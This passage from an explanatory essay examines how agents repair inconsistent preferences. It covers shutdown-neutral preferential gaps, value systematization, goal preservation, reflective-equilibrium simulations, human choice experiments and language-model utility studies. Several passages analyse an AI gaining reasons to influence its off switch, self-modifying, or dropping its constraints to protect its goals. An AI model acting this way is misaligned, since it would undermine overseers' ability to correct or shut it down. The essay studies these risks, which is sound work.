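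The dispute bears on Thornley's proposal to build AI agents with preferential gaps between outcomes that differ in when the agent shuts down, so that they have no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing a shutdown. Another commenter on Petersen's post argued that an agent trading up from A-minus to A has to pass through B, so if it is running in A and A-minus but switched off in B, it has a reason to influence the off switch. The commenter also suspected that an agent that did not exploit such routes would notice this and modify itself.

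Petersen replied that the rule still permits the agent to end in either A or B, and that Thornley's proposal places further requirements on the agent. He had not yet worked out how an agent that met all these requirements would behave. The results therefore show that gaps can survive without causing losses, but not that the gaps will make an agent behave as its designers want.

### Complete preferences and complicated goals

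An agent that fills every gap in its preferences may still not end up with a simple goal. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives the example of a trading system that copies a profit-maximising trader whenever that trader would act legally, and otherwise makes no trade. The system maximises a utility function that gives 1 for following this policy and 0 for breaking it, so its preferences are complete and it still trades only legally. Similarly, a chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without seeking resources outside the game.

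These examples work because a utility function can depend on the agent's actions and history as well as on the state of the world. But if utility can depend on all of these, maximising it rules out very little behaviour. Even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. Bales similarly concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the goals an AI is likely to develop sometimes matter more than the formal model that describes its decisions.

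An AI that improves itself might regard its constraints as errors and remove them. The 2026 post questions this by comparing two human cases. A person may resent having to ask a colleague's permission, but regard being kind to her partner as part of who she is. If an AI's constraints are like her kindness, it could examine them and keep them. If they are like the need for permission, it may treat each clash between a constraint and a goal as a conflict and repair it by dropping the constraint. The formal results on repair cannot be used to predict which will happen, because they apply only after the agent has identified its conflicts.

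### Treating many values as cases of one

Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a pressure toward a simpler goal that does not come from exploitation. He defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main human example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

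In Ngo's account, an agent trades simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping its existing values and goals. The implied repair rule favours values with a short description and penalises departures from what the agent already values. It can apply even without a conflict, since compatible values may still have a simpler common description. The rule leads towards simpler values, and a single value may come to dominate if a new, broader one absorbs the others.

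Some values may disappear without being absorbed into another value. Suppose an AI has ten values and recasts nine as cases of a single value. The tenth now takes up a large share of the description of its values, so dropping it would make that description much shorter. Ngo suggests that this could happen during training. He also expects AI systems to face pressure both to simplify their values and to keep them. Training tends to favour simple solutions, but it changes a network gradually, which helps preserve existing values.

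The human evidence is mixed. Ngo notes that people systematise their morals much more readily than their tastes in food, and that AIs may systematise less than people do. When he wrote the post, he knew of no AI that had systematised its beliefs at a comparably high level, and the closest case he knew of was a kind of delayed learning in neural networks. His mechanism is plausible, but there is no agreed measure of the trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, so we cannot use it to predict how far the process will go.

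### Attachment to present values

Ngo also gives a reason to doubt the extreme version, in which an AI ends up maximising something trivial, such as the number of molecules of a particular shape. This goal would be alien to the AI's earlier values, so an AI about as conservative as a human would hesitate to adopt it. He expects early advanced systems to be more conservative than people. Human brains have less capacity and less data, so people may need simple values more than AIs do.

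In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo adds that AIs might deliberately prevent this convergence. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, for almost any goal an agent has, keeping that goal helps the agent achieve it. An agent that stops caring about something will probably do less to bring it about.

Under this argument's repair rule, an agent changes only the preferences that conflict, and changes them as little as possible. A gap in its preferences is not a conflict, so the agent would leave it alone. If the gap began to leave the agent worse off, it could change how it plans, as Thornley and Petersen suggest. This is the smallest repair when measured by the number of comparisons changed, because it changes none. An agent attached to its present values therefore has a reason to adopt these choice rules, and the rules help it keep those values, provided it has enough memory and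 foresight.

Small repairs can still add up to a large change. By swapping one pair of neighbouring jobs at a time, an agent can completely reverse a strict ranking of eight jobs in 28 steps, each of which changes a single comparison. An agent can also simplify its values gradually. Suppose the job seeker starts with weights of 4, 3 and 2 for pay, nearness and interest, then simplifies her values in stages.

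| Step | Comparisons changed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|
| She puts pay before everything, then nearness, then interest. | 1 | 1 |
| She stops caring about interest. | 4 | 5 |
| She stops caring about nearness. | 8 | 13 |

If she refuses any step that changes more than eight of her 28 comparisons, she still ends up caring only about pay, although she would have refused to make that change in a single step. If she applies the same limit to the total change from her original ranking, she stops after the second step. A conservative agent therefore needs to keep a record of its original values and compare each proposal with it.

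Even this does not stop pay from becoming the ruling value at the first step. An agent that wants to keep its values in competition has to protect that competition directly, for example by refusing any repair after which one of its values would never be overruled.

The way an agent measures change may also favour simplicity. If it counts the comparisons that change, reversing the whole ranking is the largest possible change to a strict ranking. If it instead measures a change by the length of its shortest description, reversal is one of the smallest changes, and may be smaller than swapping two particular jobs. "Ignore interest" also has a short description. An agent using this measure could therefore make sweeping changes to its preferences while counting them as small.

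There is no neutral measure of simplicity. Liberatore's results show that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and Ngo thinks we should judge a value's simplicity by the concepts an agent already uses. On that view, "human flourishing" might be nearly as simple for an advanced AI as a goal about molecules. Ngo also doubts that we can measure conservatism by how far a neural network's internal numbers move, because an AI might keep most of its goals while changing which ones it values for their own sake and which only as means.

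Attachment also protects whatever the agent values at the time, including the results of earlier simplifications. If the job seeker has come to care only about pay, she will see a proposal to care about interesting work again as a loss of pay. Bostrom's argument gives her a reason to refuse it, just as it would once have given her a reason to keep all three values. Attachment can slow a drift toward one goal, but can also make it harder to reverse.

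## What repeated repair has done in simulations, people and language models

Researchers have simulated repeated repair using reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and keeps adjusting both until they fit together. A simulation can follow thousands of agents through this process, but the main experiments with people cover only a few rounds of revision. A prominent study of language models compares finished models with one another.

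### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned the method into a computer model. An agent has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The theory must be consistent, but the commitments may conflict as long as they do not include both a sentence and its direct denial. A fixed list of arguments determines which sentences follow from which.

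The agent tries to raise a score:

score = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

- **Account** is higher the more closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- **Systematicity** is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- **Faithfulness** is lower the more of its starting commitments the agent has dropped or reversed.

The three weights add up to one. The agent picks the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. Faithfulness always measures agreement with the original commitments, so the agent can't drift away from them in small steps without lowering its score.

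Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a moral example. An agent accepts three judgements:

- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workers.

One possible principle is that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies the judgements about the judge and the man on the bridge, but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

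The agent's three original judgements were consistent, so it had no conflict to repair. It reversed one because a single principle covered the other two. This resembles value systematization, in which an agent reinterprets its values as examples of something simpler.

In these simulations, an agent accepts or rejects sentences rather than ranking options. A sentence could be a comparison such as "a is better than b", but Freivogel's main simulations use random arguments between sentences with no content, so their results apply to preferences only by analogy.

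### Where the runs stop

Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run stops, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many states. But a run may stop before reaching a global optimum, a state with the highest possible score for that starting point. Each step improves either the theory or the commitments while holding the other fixed, so the agent can miss a better state that requires changing both at once.

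The model reached a global optimum in 95% of cases when run on 500 random sets of starting commitments, using seven sentences and the same few arguments each time. It did so in 88% of cases when run from four chosen starting points with randomly varied weights.

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on a much wider range of arguments and weights. They also built three variants. One replaces the original quadratic formulas, which penalize each further mismatch more than the last, with linear ones, which penalize every mismatch equally. The other two, one quadratic and one linear, let the agent change its attitude to only one sentence each time it revises its commitments.

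These small-step variants resemble repairing one conflict at a time more closely than the original model does. According to the chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, agents in the original model often revise their commitments only once before stopping, while agents in the small-step variants need many more revisions. The following figures come from the chapters *Global Optima and Fixed Points* and *Consistency*, and count each distinct endpoint of a simulation once.

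| Variant | Endpoints that are global optima | Global optima that some run reaches | Endpoints still inconsistent after an inconsistent start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (quadratic) | 76% | 49% | 54% |
| Linear | 73% | 33% | 58% |
| Quadratic, small steps | 33% | 27% | 55% |
| Linear, small steps | 45% | 14% | 36% |

Small steps therefore make a good result less likely on average, and the problem gets worse as the number of sentences grows. For agents that can revise all their commitments at once, the share of optimal endpoints stays roughly level. But when systematicity is weighted more heavily than account, the linear small-step variant reaches global optima more often than any other variant. Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the behaviour depends too much on the details of a simulation to say which variant is best overall.

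The last column shows that an agent can stop repairing while its commitments still conflict. Earlier, an agent got stuck with a cycle because it could not reverse the same comparison twice. Here the agent can still make changes, but none would raise its score. Its theory must be consistent, so making its commitments more consistent tends to improve account, but moving them away from their inconsistent starting point lowers faithfulness.

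In the linear variants, agents always removed an initial inconsistency when account had more weight than faithfulness, and never did when it had less. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* proves that, in every global optimum, the commitments match the theory exactly if account has more weight, and include every starting commitment if faithfulness has more. In the quadratic variants, the change between these two kinds of behaviour is gradual.

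Repairs rarely made matters worse. When the starting commitments were consistent, between 1% and 5% of the endpoints were inconsistent.

### Whether the same start leads to the same result

In the original model, path dependence arises only when two revisions score equally well and the program chooses between them at random. The order in which the agent notices conflicts cannot matter, because it considers all its commitments together.

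Beisbart and colleagues give an example with five starting judgements. One principle implies judgements 1, 2 and 3 and contradicts 4. Another implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 2. The agent cannot adopt both principles. As in the three-option cycle, it has no reason to prefer one solution over another, so this example has two global optima.

Freivogel measured how often such ties matter by running the original model from 26,000 starting points. He counted only full equilibria, which are global optima whose commitments exactly match what the theory implies. About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those (10,440) led to only one.

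Random tie-breaks alone therefore produced more than one full equilibrium from nearly a quarter of these starting points. The true rate of path dependence could be higher, because the count excludes endpoints that failed the test. Ties are also likely to be more common in realistic problems, which involve many more than seven sentences. In Freivogel and Cacean's wider tests, 58% of the simulations had more than one global optimum.

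Freivogel also paired starting points that had the same arguments but different commitments. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%), both led to the same one. An agent's starting commitments therefore matter more than how it breaks ties.

Agents that ended with different commitments sometimes still moved closer together. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if an agent could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise comes from agents removing their own contradictions, because an inconsistent set is not compatible with anything. However, 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended incompatible.

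Freivogel tested whether the method can justify almost anything by trying every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. Each set had 2,186 starting points, of which a median of 870 led to a full equilibrium. These ended in a median of only 22 different equilibria, so the method greatly reduced the number of complete views an agent could end up with. But every sentence in every set was accepted in one equilibrium and rejected in another, so the method didn't settle any single judgement for all starting points.

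### The effect of the weight on systematicity

Freivogel expected systematicity to help agents agree, because it limits the theories they can adopt. He repeated the simulations with five sets of weights. Three of these give faithfulness the same weight, 0.10, so comparing them shows the effect of moving weight from account to systematicity.

| Weight on systematicity | Starting points with only one result | Pairs with the same result | Different results per set of arguments (median) |
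|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.35 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.55 | 83% | 34% | 16 |

More systematicity clearly reduces the number of different results. Its effect on path dependence is less clear, because the share of starting points with only one result falls slightly before it rises. The rows also describe different sets of agents, since each includes only starting points that led to a full equilibrium, and which ones do so depends on the weights.

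*General Ensemble Properties* even reports evidence for the opposite. In the quadratic variants, the average number of global optima for a given starting point rises with the weight on systematicity. A likely reason is that all single-principle theories get the same systematicity score, which makes ties more common. Most of these global optima are not full equilibria, so Freivogel's count leaves them out.

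### Agents that meet one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, model a process closer to repairing conflicts as they surface. Their agents do not have every case in front of them at the start. Each begins with a principle and considers one case at a time, which the model describes by a series of yes-or-no features. When the principle and the agent's intuition about a case disagree, the agent has four options:

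- ignore the intuition
- put the case aside for later
- change the principle
- change how closely a case has to fit the principle

Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that each agent reaches an equilibrium, so it provides no evidence about whether such a process would stop by itself. They wanted to know whether different agents would reach the same equilibrium. Left to themselves, the agents tended to diverge. To agree, they needed a great deal in common, such as the same intuitions, starting principle and way of handling conflicts, and even then they could reach different equilibria.

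These simulations suggest that different choices along the way can be enough to produce disagreement, which critics of reflective equilibrium often blame on different starting points. Two agents might start with the same principle and consider the same cases until one ignores an intuition that the other accommodates by changing the principle. From then on, they judge new cases by different principles.

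Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against comparing their model directly with Beisbart and colleagues' model, because the two represent different processes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model is more relevant to an agent that discovers its conflicts gradually, and it gives less reason to expect a single result.

### Whether the agents' views become simpler

The simulations also show how much of an agent's original view survives. The original model measures systematicity as follows:

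systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences the theory implies)²

In the example with five starting judgements, the agent at one stage holds two principles that together imply seven sentences, which gives a systematicity of 1 − (1/7)² = 48/49. One of these principles is just judgement 1. Dropping it raises systematicity to 1, so the agent removes judgement 1 from its theory and then from its commitments. It also reverses judgement 2, which the remaining principle contradicts. The agent therefore keeps only three of its five starting judgements, even though they were consistent with one another.

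The chapter *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness* reports how often the agents ended with a single principle, how often their theory and commitments matched exactly, and how often they kept everything they started with.

| Variant | Single principle | Exact match | All starting commitments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (quadratic) | 58% | 17% | 20% |
| Linear | 72% | 38% | 57% |
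| Quadratic, small steps | 49% | 14% | 8% |
| Linear, small steps | 50% | 64% | 36% |

Between about half and three-quarters of the endpoints have a theory with only one principle, and the share rises with the weight on systematicity. The share is higher among global optima, at 73% for the quadratic formula and 88% for the linear one. An agent that was better at maximising its score would therefore end with a single principle more often.

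A single principle need not determine everything the agent accepts. In the original model, 58% of endpoints have one principle, but theory and commitments match exactly in only 17%. Most agents with a single principle therefore either hold judgements it does not imply or have not accepted everything it does imply.

The scoring rule may also exaggerate the trend, because it gives every single-principle theory the maximum systematicity score, even if the theory implies nothing beyond itself. The chapter suggests that this flaw may explain the high shares. In the most extreme case, an agent ends with one principle and one commitment. According to *Trivial Endpoints*, such endpoints make up 1% to 8% of distinct endpoints, depending on the variant. In the linear small-step variant, however, 32% of the routes a run could take led to such an endpoint.

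The simulations show that an agent with a preference for simplicity may give up judgements that did not conflict with any others. We cannot conclude from them that repair by itself leads to simplicity, because the designers included that preference in the score.

Small steps did not help the agents keep their starting commitments either. With the quadratic formula, agents that could revise everything at once kept all their starting commitments in 20% of endpoints, compared with 8% for agents that took small steps. These figures count each endpoint once, however many routes lead to it, so they are not the probability that a given run keeps every commitment.

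### People who revise choices that break their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard inconsistent choices as mistakes. Subjects first said which standard axioms of choice, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answer. They then chose between lotteries. If a choice broke an axiom a subject had selected, she could reconsider both the choice and the axiom.

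Many subjects wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit them. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in the online appendix that 60% of subjects selected all six standard axioms. 65% selected none of the control rules, which were listed with the axioms to check that people were not agreeing with whatever they read.

This experiment is good evidence that people often see a conflict as something to repair, and that many would rather change a particular choice than give up a general rule. It does not show what repeated repair would do, because it did not follow subjects through a long series of conflicts, each caused by the previous repair.

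Subjects may also have changed their choices because the experiment presented the rules as worth following. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on this question and notes that both of the main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". If people keep breaking an axiom after they understand it, the axiom may be a poor standard for them, and those choices would not need repair.

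### Orderly preferences with an arbitrary starting point

People's preferences can also be consistent with one another and still depend on an accident. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Those with high numbers offered much more than those with low ones, but nearly all of them, whatever their number, offered more for the better of two wines.

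In another experiment, they found that the order of suggested payments affected how much people asked for. Subjects heard three unpleasant sounds and said how much money they would need to listen to each one again. Before each answer, the experimenters suggested a payment. Some subjects were given suggestions of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others were given the same three in reverse. Those who started with 90 cents kept asking for more than the other group, even when the suggestion had fallen to 10.

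The size of this effect is in doubt. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the experiments with unpleasant sounds in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found that the first number had much less influence. The original results still show that people can fit later valuations to an arbitrary first one without contradicting themselves, so a lack of cycles is little evidence of where preferences came from.

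In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak studied how preferences change as people make a decision. Participants rated features of jobs, such as the salary, the office and the commute, and later chose between two job offers, each better in some respects and worse in others. As they began to favour one offer, they rated its advantages more highly and those of the other offer less highly, even before making a final decision. Giving one job an attractive location could shift the choice, and the ratings of unrelated features shifted with it.

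This is a small-scale version of competing values losing their independence. By the time the job seeker chose, pay and a short commute would no longer conflict as strongly for her. But in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon and his co-authors found that such shifts had largely faded when they asked people again later. A temporary shift can make a decision easier without changing what a person values in the long run, so these experiments are weak evidence for lasting drift.

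### Language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then checked whether a single scale of utilities could predict its answers. The answers of more capable models contained fewer cycles and fitted a single scale better.

This resembles what repeated repair might produce, but the study compares different models rather than following one model as it finds and removes its own cycles. Larger models might have fewer cycles because training removed them, because they read the questions more reliably, or because they learned from more consistent text. The results therefore do not show whether a model's repairs would stop or depend on their order, and they bear only indirectly on drift. The models in the study are also well over a year old.

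The method may also hide ties and gaps, because a model that must pick one of two outcomes will seem to have a preference even if it has none. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that language models' apparent values can depend on small details of how researchers question them, including whether a neutral answer is available. Asking each question many times helps, because a model with no preference may split its answers evenly. But an even split could mean either a tie or a gap, and to tell which, researchers would need something like the ten-euro test of the two flats.

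In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its answers to harmful requests several times. Each time, the program drew one principle at random from a written list, and the model revised its answer to fit it. A separate model that scored the answers rated them as less harmful after each revision, and the first revision brought most of the improvement.

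The shrinking gains are consistent with the revisions approaching an endpoint. However, the researchers fixed the number of revisions in advance, so the process stopped there whether or not an answer needed further change. The model also revised only individual answers, while the list of principles stayed the same.
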